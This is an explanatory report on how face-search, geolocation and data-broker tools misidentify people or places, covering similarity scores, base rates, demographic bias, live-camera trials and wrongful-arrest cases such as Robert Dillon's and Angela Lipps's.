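# When AI tools identify the wrong person or place: causes, harms and standards

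## How a tool links a person to a place, and what can go wrong

Several kinds of software now help people find out who someone is and where that person lives or has been. Face-search engines compare a photograph with stored faces. Geolocation tools work out where someone took a photograph, or where a phone or computer is. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records, supply home addresses. Chatbots answer the same questions in ordinary prose. Police forces, shops, reporters and private individuals use these tools, and the answers are often right. When an answer is wrong but looks certain, police may arrest the wrong person or raid the wrong house, and private users may harass someone who did nothing wrong.

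In this invented example, a doorbell camera films a man taking a parcel from a porch. The householder uploads a still to a face-search website, which returns six similar faces from the public web, the top one marked "94%". That photo comes from a running club's website, where a caption names the man pictured. She enters his name and the town in a people-search site, pays a few pounds and gets a street address. That evening she and her brother drive there and hammer on the door.

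### From the photograph to the front door

The still is the input, called the probe image in face search. The software compares it with a gallery of stored faces. As the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains, the software reduces each face to a template, which is a set of extracted features. It then compares templates to compute a similarity score, a number for how alike two faces are by the algorithm's measure. The six faces on the householder's screen are the candidates, ranked by score.

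At this point she has faces but no name or address. The name comes from a caption and the address from a broker's file. Connecting them takes record linkage, which means deciding whether entries in different databases belong to the same person, in this case whether the runner in the caption is also the man in the broker's file. She then decides to believe the result and drives to the address.

Police searches follow much the same course but involve more people. An expert statement published by the US association of criminal defence lawyers describes a New York police system that produced 200 or more possible matches per search (NACDL, 2019). According to Garvie (2023), candidate lists run from no photographs to hundreds, and the officer who ran the search chooses which, if any, is a likely match. So a person often makes a judgement before anyone has a name, as well as at the end of the process.

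Each step adds to the chance of error. If the face match, the name and the address are each right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 times in 100. The householder's screen shows the address but not how uncertain the face match and the name were.

A photograph can also reveal a place when it shows no face. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* shows that vision-language models, AI systems that process pictures and text together, can infer a location from an image. The output is an estimated point, which means little without an error radius, the distance from that point within which the true place should lie with a stated probability.

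### Wrong person, wrong place, old address

The visit to the house can go wrong in three ways. The first is a false match, a result that links images or records of two different people. The runner may only look like the man on the porch. Even if the caption is accurate and the address is the runner's own, the householder then confronts a bystander, someone with no connection to the matter whom the tool wrongly points to.

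The face search can also correctly identify the runner who took the parcel, but the tool chain then gives the address of another man with the same name across town. Linking the two men's records is also a false match, made in a database instead of a photograph. A geolocation tool can get the place wrong more directly, by putting a picture in the wrong street or country.

Or the runner did take the parcel and did live at that address, but moved out two years ago, and a family with small children lives there now. The record was correct when someone made it. Only a date on the record or a check on who lives there now would expose the problem, not a comparison of faces or names.

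It matters which of these errors has occurred, because fixing one does not fix the others. A sharper photograph or a better algorithm makes it less likely that the tool will identify the wrong person, but does not correct an old address. A tester who reports that a face-search engine is 99 per cent accurate has measured only one link, and an error in another may still lead someone to the wrong door.

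### Why a score is not a probability

The "94%" beside the runner's face does not necessarily mean there is a 94 per cent chance that he is the person the tool's user is trying to identify or locate. Patrick Grother, a computer scientist who has run face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates this in a set of slides with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One company's algorithm gives the pair a score of 6803.72 and another's gives it 0.4118, and both count as a strong match. Each algorithm has its own scale, and NIST notes in its test results that scores are not comparable between algorithms. Scores also tend to rise with the size of the gallery, because a larger gallery contains more people who look alike.

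The operator sets a threshold, and the software treats any score above it as a match. Such a score shows only that two faces are similar. How strongly that similarity supports an identification depends on how common such a face is. If the man on the porch has an ordinary face, many other men will also score highly. Morrison (2016), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, used simulations to show that methods based only on similarity measure the strength of evidence inadequately, because they ignore how typical the features are in the relevant population.

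People give similarity scores more authority than they deserve, and *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes much of this to the "prosecutor's fallacy". The fallacy is to conclude that someone with a high score is probably the right person because a stranger would rarely score that high. This inference is especially unreliable when the software has compared the probe image with millions of strangers, because even a small fraction of them can be many people.

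The worst case is a search for someone who is not in the gallery. Real searches are nearly always open-set, meaning that the person sought may not be in the gallery. Some face in it must be the most similar, so a search without a similarity threshold always produces a top candidate. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) add in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that the similarity score alone is an unreliable guide to whether that candidate is the right person or just the nearest lookalike.

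The accuracy of a face search depends on whether the person is in the gallery being searched, which the user usually does not know. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software behind face searches in the UK's Police National Database, using good-quality photographs and a gallery of about 180,000 images. The top candidate was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery. When the person was absent and the software applied no threshold, any candidate it returned was necessarily wrong.

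That fact is an example of a base rate, which is how often an answer would be true before anyone considers the tool's result. If half of a police force's probe images show people who are in its gallery, even this very good software, with no threshold, gives a correct top candidate in about half of all searches. If a tenth of the images do, it gives a correct top candidate in about a tenth of searches. For the householder, the base rate is the chance that a photograph of the parcel thief is on the websites the search engine covers, and she doesn't know that chance.

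### What "confident" covers

People call an answer confident for several reasons, most obviously because it comes with a percentage. NACDL's expert found that some police systems displayed a result in the form "Match 96.03%", while others gave a whole number out of an unknown total or showed no score. The two decimal places suggest a measurement, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* cautions that a confidence level attached to a match may not correspond to the true probability that the match is right. Advertised accuracy figures have a similar defect. Grother explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can state the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm, because the software makes different kinds of error, such as matching the wrong person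 and missing the right one.

A single answer also looks certain. One candidate may have been a much better match than the rest, or someone may have set the system to display only one result. If the website in the example had shown the householder only the runner, she would have had even less reason to wonder about the other five.

Exact addresses mislead in a different way, because a data broker's file shows a house number in the same format whether the entry is a week or ten years old. Similarly, six decimal places of latitude mark a spot about ten centimetres across, even when the estimate behind them is rough. A chatbot may give no number, only a fluent sentence that names a person or a street without a "perhaps", so the reader can judge its reliability only by its tone.

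The test for all of these is calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a tool labels a hundred identifications "90%", about ninety should be correct. Forensic laboratories apply the idea to a different quantity, the likelihood ratio. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, explains that a ratio of 1,000 should mean that two pictures of one person would produce the score in question 1,000 times as often as pictures of two different people. The ratio is much more informative than a raw score, but it is not the probability that the pictures show the same person, which also depends on the base rate. A ratio of 1,000 may make the identification nearly certain for a suspect whom other evidence had already placed at the scene, yet leave someone picked out of several million photographs very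 probably innocent.

Geradts also insists that the ratio should hold for the case at hand and not just on average. This is hard to achieve, because a tool that is well calibrated overall can still overstate the ratio for a particular person. In tests with computer-generated faces, a single calibration for everyone overstated the ratio for some ethnic groups and understated it for others. The extremes differed by a factor of more than five. The errors ran in the same direction in collections of real faces, though their size varied.

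### The human check

Most of these systems leave the final decision to a person. On the way to the house, the brother says that the runner's ears look wrong, but the householder replies that the website gave the match 94 per cent. The householder is showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, describes this bias as "blind trust in automated decision-making".

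But people make mistakes even when no algorithm's verdict influences them. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had scored as alike, without revealing the algorithms' conclusions. When the pairs showed different people, the volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of those that would pass only a looser threshold and 21 per cent of those that would pass a strict one. The researchers had picked the most similar pairs in each range, so these rates are somewhat high, but the photographs were also far better than most camera footage. A strict threshold lets through fewer false matches, but those are harder for a person to catch.

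Witnesses can also mistake a lookalike for the right person. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), 104 participants learned a face and then looked for it in a lineup of six photographs. In some lineups, the researchers replaced the right person with the best lookalike from a face search. Participants picked the lookalike in 8 per cent of lineups when the search had covered 500 images, and in 20 per cent when it had covered 24,000. Participants who picked someone were also more confident when the search had covered 24,000 images than when it had covered 5,000, but not significantly more confident than when it had covered 500. The experiment used only eight target faces, and police galleries are far larger than the ones searched here.

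A witness in that position is repeating the tool's error, since the search chose the face for its resemblance to the culprit. Corroboration therefore has to be evidence for an identification that does not depend on the tool's result, such as a phone record or a receipt. Many police forces accept this principle on paper, but no such rule binds the householder. Garvie reports that most US agencies treat a match as an investigative lead, which may start an inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest or search. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky took the same position on arrests.

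### Who gets hurt

A tool can also harm the person sought when every step works, by exposing someone who had reason to stay hidden or simply a right to be left alone. If a violent man searches with a photograph of the former partner who left him and gets a current address, the result may be a disaster. *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, a report by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), shows how little it can take to expose people. Reporters in Belgium obtained a free sample of phone-location data from a US broker, covering two weeks of 2025 and about a million devices, and found that they could identify people in it.

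A wrong answer can harm people other than the one being searched for. The National Physical Laboratory notes that in police searches, a false match does not directly affect the unknown person in the probe image, but it may affect people in the database, who can become suspects. The unknown person may even gain if the police stop looking. A wrong address can also harm people who are not in any database and have never put a photograph online, such as the family in the runner's old house.

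A bystander typically does not know that a search took place. Nobody asks the runner where he was that afternoon until two angry people are at his door, and he cannot correct a record he has never seen. This also makes the harm hard to count. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented US wrongful arrests tied to face recognition by March 2026, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen in June. The National Academies found that no comprehensive figures exist, and people who never learn why the police came cannot report that face recognition was involved.

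Better accuracy helps bystanders but makes the tool more dangerous to people in hiding. The National Academies separate concerns about poor performance from concerns about the misuse of technology that performs well, and hold that each needs its own policy response. The choice of match threshold also affects who bears the errors. In the British test, at a threshold of 0.70, the software returned at least one innocent person in 32.6 per cent of searches for someone absent from the gallery. At 0.90 it returned none, but the share of searches that found the right person when that person was present fell from 99.8 to 91.9 per cent. Those missed matches affect investigators and victims instead of strangers.

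## How face search produces a wrong match

Face search software can point to the wrong person because it rates two strangers as more alike than it should, or because the person sought is missing from the gallery and the software still has to return somebody. Both problems come from the way the software compares faces.

### Turning a face into numbers

The software first detects the face in a photograph, then rotates and crops the picture so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network converts the crop into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, often several hundred of them. The system stores this vector as a template. Its individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the width of a nose. Developers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction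 and pictures of different people produce vectors that point in different directions.

Training never separates every pair of people. Two strangers' vectors may lie close together because the strangers look alike, because the training data included few faces like theirs, or because the pictures are too blurred to show what distinguishes them.

To compare two vectors, many systems use cosine similarity, one of the methods mentioned in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). For a probe vector a and a gallery vector b, each with n numbers, the formula is:

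similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If each vector had only three numbers and the probe were (1, 2, 2), a gallery face at (2, 2, 1) would score 8/9, or about 0.89, and one at (2, 1, −2) would score 0. The software would rank the first face above the second, but 0.89 describes the angle between two vectors and, like any similarity score, is not a probability. The same caution applies to the "93 percent match" for Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested after a face search.

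The simplest search repeats this calculation for every face in the gallery and sorts the results. Some developers then adjust each score based on the others. In an example from NIST, the adjustment raises the top score from 9.81 to 10 and lowers the runner-up's from 6.626 to 5.026, widening the gap between them. Because of this adjustment, the same two photographs can get different scores in different galleries. Other developers arrange the vectors in a graph, which lets the software search quickly without comparing the probe with every face.

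### Why a list always has a first place

Suppose the three highest scores in a search are 0.71, 0.48 and 0.46, and the top face is the right one. If somebody deletes that face from the gallery and runs the search again, the second face moves into first place, still at 0.48. A careful user might notice that the best score is now much lower, but only if the screen shows scores and the user knows what counts as a good score on that system.

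A threshold lets the software return nobody when no face in the gallery scores high enough. Testers measure its effect with two error rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return at least one face at or above the threshold. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right face.

NIST explains that police systems have historically applied no threshold and returned a fixed number of candidates. Their false-alarm rate is therefore 100 per cent. Somebody has to rule out each wrong candidate by comparing photographs or checking other information.

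A poor photograph of the right person may get a low score and still rank first, so a score threshold high enough to exclude strangers would also exclude that person. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the search often ranked the right person first, but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones. Algorithms have improved since then, but investigators still have to work with poor photographs.

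Investigators also have an incentive to prefer a longer list. A shorter one means less work when the photograph is good, but it may leave them with no lead when the photograph is bad. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

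A system with a threshold can still end up returning somebody in most searches. Grother outlines a search in Clearview AI, a US company that lets police forces search photographs gathered from the public web. The operator starts with a similarity threshold of 45 and correctly gets nothing, because no face scores that high. The operator may then lower the threshold to 42, which returns two faces with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. Both become leads for a person to compare, although neither met the original threshold.

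### The arithmetic of a large gallery

The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. Apple puts this rate at about one in a million for Face ID, its phones' face lock, and warns that the risk is higher for twins, siblings and children under 13. That is a good rate for a phone, which compares the person holding it with one enrolled face. A search of 10 million faces makes 10 million comparisons, so the same rate produces about 10 false matches.

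Suppose the person sought is in the gallery in half of all searches, and the software finds that person in 90 per cent of those searches. An average search then returns 0.45 right matches (0.5 × 0.9) and 10 wrong ones, so about 4 per cent of returned matches are right (0.45 / 10.45). If the false-match rate is one in a billion instead, an average search returns 0.01 wrong matches, and about 98 per cent of returned matches are right (0.45 / 0.46).

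The table below repeats the calculation with other assumptions. In every row, the software finds the right person nine times in ten when that person is in the gallery.

| Faces in gallery | False-match rate per comparison | Person is in gallery | Wrong matches per search | Right matches per search | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | half the time | 10 | 0.45 | 4% |
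| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | half the time | 0.01 | 0.45 | 98% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 time in 100 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 47% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | half the time | 1 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 10 billion | 1 in 1 billion | half the time | 10 | 0.45 | 4% |

The 98 per cent figure falls below 50 per cent if the person sought is rarely in the gallery, to 31 per cent if the false-match rate is a hundred times higher for the kind of face or photograph being searched, and back to 4 per cent if the gallery is a thousand times larger.

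The 4 per cent figure, however, somewhat understates the software's accuracy because it treats all the returned faces alike. The right person, when present, will usually score higher than the 10 strangers. A user who looks only at the top candidate could therefore be right in up to 45 per cent of searches, which is much better than 4 per cent but still less than half.

The assumption that strangers resemble each other only by chance also fails in real galleries. Grother notes that about 0.7 per cent of Americans are identical twins, and a strict threshold may not separate them. In NIST's tests with 12 million mugshots, some pairs labelled as different people score as high as pairs of the same person, because of twins, siblings and clerical errors that list one person under two identities. When the error is clerical, the software has recognised the face correctly, but an investigator may still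 get the wrong name.

Multiplying the false-match rate by the size of the gallery is also only an approximation, because it assumes that the software makes a separate comparison with every face. NIST cautions that this calculation does not work for some other designs, including some whose false-alarm rates stay flat as the gallery grows. A buyer therefore needs a test of the whole search on a gallery of realistic size, and cannot rely on a figure for single comparisons.

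### What the best algorithms achieve

With good photographs, the leading algorithms do better than the favourable example above. NIST continually tests software submitted by developers, using it to search large collections that the developers have never seen. According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*, the test compares algorithms by their miss rates at a false-alarm rate of three per 1,000 searches. In a gallery of 12 million, that is about one false match in four billion comparisons, if each comparison is independent.

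The miss rates are low too. In 2023, software from the French company Idemia matched 99.88 per cent correctly in the 12-million mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. If half the people sought were in such a gallery, more than 99 per cent of the matches returned would be right. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its newest algorithm ranked first in every mugshot category, including the 12-million-person one. It also reported that the algorithm made over 40 per cent fewer errors in NIST's visa and border test than its 2025 entry. In early 2024, the Japanese company NEC had come first in several categories, and the Chinese companies Cloudwalk and SenseTime in the rest.

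These figures come from searches with a threshold. NIST also publishes results without one, which show how often the right face comes first, counting only searches for people who are in the gallery. NIST considers this measure suitable for investigations in which a person reviews the candidates.

A larger gallery also raises the miss rate if the operator sets a stricter threshold to keep the false alarm rate steady. ID Tech Wire reports that NIST has measured how both rates change with population size.

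Grother tested the software on his own face by placing a 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searching for it with later photographs. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when he wore sunglasses in one photograph and had his head turned by 60 degrees in another. In 2026, a full side view from 2014 also worked. For one of the remaining photographs, the portrait was not among the first 50 candidates. The test covers only one man, with a good portrait in the gallery, but it shows that the software can match photographs that are far from passport-style poses.

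Accuracy is a little lower for side views in general. ROC (2024), a US face recognition company, reported that several algorithms ranked the right face first in about 95 per cent of searches when they matched frontal mugshots to profile ones in a database of 1.6 million. In the other 5 per cent, a system without a threshold would have ranked someone else first.

### Blur, distance and age

When a bad photograph leads to a wrong match, it is usually because the photograph lowers the right person's score and a lookalike ranks first. With a minimum score threshold, the same photograph would often produce no result.

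Very small face images can also cause the software to give two different people a high similarity score. Grother shows this happening in a comparison involving a face of only 32 by 24 pixels. Enlarging such an image before the comparison adds no information about the person. He also shows that both error rates rise as the head turns away from the camera. He advises keeping such images out of the software altogether, because it works reliably only within a certain range of pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution.

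Video makes the task harder because people move and don't look at the camera, although it also offers many frames to choose from. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) ran algorithms from 2024 on footage that NIST had first used in 2015. The lowest miss rate fell from 9 per cent to roughly zero at a boarding gate, where people walk towards a single camera, from 35 to 5 per cent in an airport concourse, and from 26 to 1 per cent in a public space. In television footage of celebrities, whose heads were often turned and whose gallery pictures were also uncontrolled, the best algorithm still missed 20 per cent, down from 62. The tests used different gallery sizes and allowed different numbers of false matches in each setting, so the rates can be compared between years but not between settings.

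Distance also limits face search. In the same evaluation, with a gallery of 48,000 people and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, recognition was possible at 300 metres even when warm air distorted the picture, but accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres and beyond. The subjects were cooperating, and the cameras had long lenses, which few doorbell cameras have.

Faces also change with age. NIST tested a 2024 Clearview algorithm on a gallery of 1.6 million photographs of people arriving by air. When the gallery picture showed a young teenager and the probe image was ten years newer, the search missed 15.5 per cent of females and 22.3 per cent of males. Recognition worked best for people aged 30 to 60. According to Grother, some other algorithms did much better. An old school photograph is therefore a weak basis for finding an adult or ruling one out.

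### Why some groups get more false matches

A single false-match rate for a system also does not show who is most likely to suffer from its errors. NIST illustrates this with an invented gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man. If police run 1,000 searches for women who are not in the gallery, they can expect about 200 false matches (1,000 × 20,000 / 100,000). They can expect eight from 1,000 searches for men who are not in it, so women get 25 times as many false matches even though they make up only a fifth of the gallery.

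The rate of false matches can differ greatly between demographic groups. At the same match threshold, one algorithm wrongly matched two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and two different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. An operator could in principle set a stricter threshold for the second group, but a search system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph.

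NIST's one-to-many test measures the same problem in full searches, comparing good visa-style photographs with a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing pictures of some 350,000 people. One algorithm gave false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, while another kept every group's rate within about three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to err. For this reason, NIST warns against applying the ratios to other galleries. Even after a correction for group size, the estimated false-match rate for West African women was about 60 times that for Eastern European women under one algorithm, and four times under another.

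These differences first became widely known through NIST's December 2019 report on demographic effects, which found that many algorithms produced more false matches among African and Asian faces than among white European ones. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019), an annex on race and sex, describes mugshot searches that isolated one demographic factor at a time. Even the worse rates were often as low as one in 10,000, so one response to the report was to question whether the differences mattered. NIST answers that a search multiplies these rates by the number of faces in the gallery.

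Since then, some developers have reduced the differences, and a 2024 international standard requires testers to report summary measures of how evenly errors are spread across groups. But NIST still finds more false matches among Asian and African faces, women, old people and the very young, with some exceptions. It recommends setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest false-alarm rate. That protects the worst-affected group but causes more missed matches for everyone.

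Critics have argued that NIST's photographs are too clean to represent real use. NIST accepts that its pictures don't include every possible defect, but replies that the differences in false matches between demographic groups appear even with good photographs. Poor photographs may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm, and nobody has fully measured this. Poor photographs do raise miss rates, sometimes more for one group than another. For example, a badly exposed picture may lose more detail in darker skin. A better camera would help with this, but would not correct a network trained on too few African or Asian faces.

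### Police files, the open web and live cameras

A police search of stored images usually starts with a picture from someone else's camera, such as a still from a shop. The gallery it is compared against is large and contains mostly fairly good photographs. Wilding and Boffey report that British forces search more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. This gallery is clearly limited to people who have been in custody, so it does not include a thief with no record.

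Face searches of the public web have no such boundary. Clearview serves police forces, while PimEyes lets the public search the web by face. The pictures in these collections vary in quality and age, one person may appear many times, and the web page a result leads to may not give the right name. A larger collection is more likely to include the person sought, but also more likely to include a stranger who looks enough like them to match. At a false-match rate of one in a billion, a collection of 10 billion different faces would produce about 10 false matches per search. NIST tests Clearview's algorithm on NIST's own photographs and gallery, so the results measure the software and not the service that Clearview's customers use.

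Live cameras reverse the usual search by comparing many probe images with a small gallery. The gallery is a short watchlist, and the probe images are the faces of everyone who walks past. Most of these people are not on the list, so the correct result is nearly always no alert. The police can choose where to put the camera, and they can set a strict threshold because missing someone leaves them no worse off than they were without the camera.

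One of the largest public results comes from Western Australia. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that a trial from June to October 2026 scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments at 43 locations. The force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) names NEC as the system's vendor. The system generated 292 alerts, and police made 122 arrests. Nine alerts were wrong, which the police give as an error rate of 0.00065 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, quotes the police commissioner as saying that nobody was arrested because of a false alert, though each false alert led to an interaction with the person concerned.

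Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate, which depends on the denominator. Dividing the nine false alerts by all the faces scanned gives about one in 153,000, a fair estimate of the risk to a passer-by. Dividing them by all the alerts gives 3.1 per cent, the figure an officer needs when the system flags somebody. The published totals do not include people on the list whom the cameras missed, so a system that never raised an alert would have had an error rate of zero.

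British deployments have had similar results on a smaller scale. Essex Police made 383,356 match attempts and got 61 alerts, one of them wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports no wrong alerts in a November 2025 trial at the port of Holyhead, but the trial scanned only about 7,500 faces. At the Western Australian rate, a trial of that size would produce a false alert only about one time in 20, so the absence of false alerts at Holyhead is weak evidence of accuracy.

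Live systems can also produce many false matches. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the one in Rite Aid's pharmacies generated thousands. According to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *WA Police Facial Recognition*, audited field data from live police trials is scarce. The Western Australian figures come from the police force itself, and its evaluation of the trial is internal.

Even if the trial's figures are exactly right, they are little guide to a search that starts with a poor still. AAP's *AI-assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* reported early in the trial that the watchlist covered about 8,000 people. If it stayed that size, with one picture each, the cameras made about 11 billion comparisons, and nine false matches would be roughly one in every 1.2 billion comparisons. At the same rate, about 1.5 per cent of searches of Britain's 19 million custody photographs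 for people who aren't in them would give a false match, over 2,000 times the trial's rate per face scanned.

That calculation still assumes equally good pictures and an equally strict threshold. Western Australia Police Force used what it calls a conservative threshold, but an investigator with a blurred still from a shop camera may use no threshold, and so get a candidate from every search. The officers in Perth could also ask the person in front of them for a name within a minute. Someone whose old custody photograph is the top search result is not there to answer, and may learn of the match only when the police arrive.

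## From a wrong face match to an arrest

Eight months before his arrest, Robert Dillon, the Florida man with the "93 percent match", told the police they had the wrong man. Much of what is public about his case comes from a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, helped him bring. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) quotes police notes and the warrant application, but it gives one side of a dispute, and some of its details about the search are only what his lawyers believe happened.

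### Robert Dillon and the regular customer

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. She refused and phoned her mother, and the man left with his food. The next morning an officer watched the restaurant's surveillance video and took two photos of the screen with his phone. In both, the man's face is blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Photographing a screen also adds glare and distorts colours. Dillon's lawyers believe the police used these photos for the face search instead of a frame exported from the video.

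The restaurant's manager gave the lead investigator a better clue when she said the man was a regular customer whom she had seen several times. A regular customer probably lives or works nearby, and his earlier visits may have left clearer video. The man had also collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or through an app, which would normally leave an account or payment record. The lawyers believe the investigator asked for neither the older video nor the order records. The investigator searched booking photographs and the county sex offender registry, found no match, and sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies.

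On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that he had run the pictures through a face recognition program. The investigator noted "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe the sergeant did not mention the quality of the pictures, the number of other candidates or their scores, and they found no sign that the investigator asked about these.

It is not even clear which gallery of images was searched. The ACLU of Florida's original *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, named FACES, a system run by the Pinellas County sheriff that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photographs. The lawyers dropped that claim in July and no longer name the sheriff as a defendant. Without knowing the software and the gallery, an outsider cannot tell whether 93 was a high score.

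The investigator phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach, and had only ever passed its exit on the highway. He also said he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, the investigator replied, "I'm convinced it's you." Dillon offered to cooperate, then called his local police, where an employee told him the investigator's call sounded like a hoax.

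In January 2024 the investigator arranged two checks. In one, another officer showed the restaurant manager six photographs, one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 per cent sure. She knew the customer by sight, but she had been busy on the night and more than two months had passed. Nobody showed photographs to the girl. Action News Jax's *AI, Wrong Guy*, citing a police report, reports that two witnesses picked Dillon, while his lawyers describe only one.

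The other check was a search of number-plate cameras for Dillon's two vehicles. No camera in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach, had recorded either vehicle on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This was evidence against the match, and unlike the lineup, it did not depend on what anyone looked like. It didn't prove that Dillon was at home, because cameras miss cars and he could have travelled some other way.

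According to the lawyers, the investigator then did nothing on the case for six months. On 31 July he applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application cited the 93 per cent figure and noted that the manager had picked the same man as the face search, as though one result confirmed the other. It left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, his scar, the distance to his home and the manager's remark about a regular customer. It also omitted the poor quality of the pictures and the department's written policy that face search results are "strictly investigative leads".

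A sheriff's deputy from Dillon's own county arrested him at home on 26 August 2024. When Dillon and his wife protested, the deputy said the investigation was Jacksonville's. Dillon spent the night in custody and borrowed against his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charge on 24 October. By then he had lost about a month's work as a crab fisherman in the best part of the season and fallen behind on his rent. It took nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record, and his police photograph stayed on private websites after the county removed it.

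The agencies involved have responded differently. Jacksonville Beach police told Action News Jax that the state attorney's office alone decides whether to proceed with a warrant. The city later declined to comment on the lawsuit, News From The States reported. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, said that if someone offered him a face match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office". He added that he couldn't speak for the other department's investigation. After Dillon sued, the Pinellas sheriff's office stated, according to his lawyers, that face search results are never "matches" and that the officer was wrong to find probable cause solely because Dillon appeared among them.

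### What cleared Angela Lipps and Jalil Richardson

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. A woman had used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars there in April and May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people police keep using it anyway*. Lipps alleges in a lawsuit, summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), that an investigator in West Fargo ran a face search on the photograph from the fake card, and that the software matched it to a picture of her on social media.

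Searching for a face from the photograph on a forged card is risky because the forger chose the photograph. If it shows someone other than the person who used the card, even a correct match leads to a person who never went to the bank. Lipps alleges that the woman on the banks' surveillance video differed from her in build, features and tattoos.

A Fargo detective compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs and concluded from her face, body type and hair that she was the culprit. Nobody from the department contacted her before US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July, while she was looking after children.

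She was detained for 162 or 163 days, 108 of them in Tennessee, although many reports give the total as six months. Coen (2026), in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, published the Fargo police's timeline, which has her arriving at the county jail in North Dakota on 30 October and leaving on 23 December. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* and her own lawsuit put her release a day later, on 24 December.

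The face match led to the arrest but does not explain the whole delay. By her own account, she spent part of her time in Tennessee settling alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case. FindLaw attributes the wait to her attempt to contest extradition. In North Dakota, the court set bail at $100,000, which she couldn't pay. The police chief said his department did not learn that she was in custody until 5 December, five weeks after she reached the local jail.

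Bank records then showed that Lipps had been in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the fraud. Her lawyer told prosecutors on 12 December that he had evidence that might clear her, and she was free within two weeks. According to PPC Land, reviewing that evidence took five minutes. The prosecutors dismissed the case without prejudice, so they can charge her again. The police said at the time only that her involvement was "not definitive", and the chief later said they had arrested someone else.

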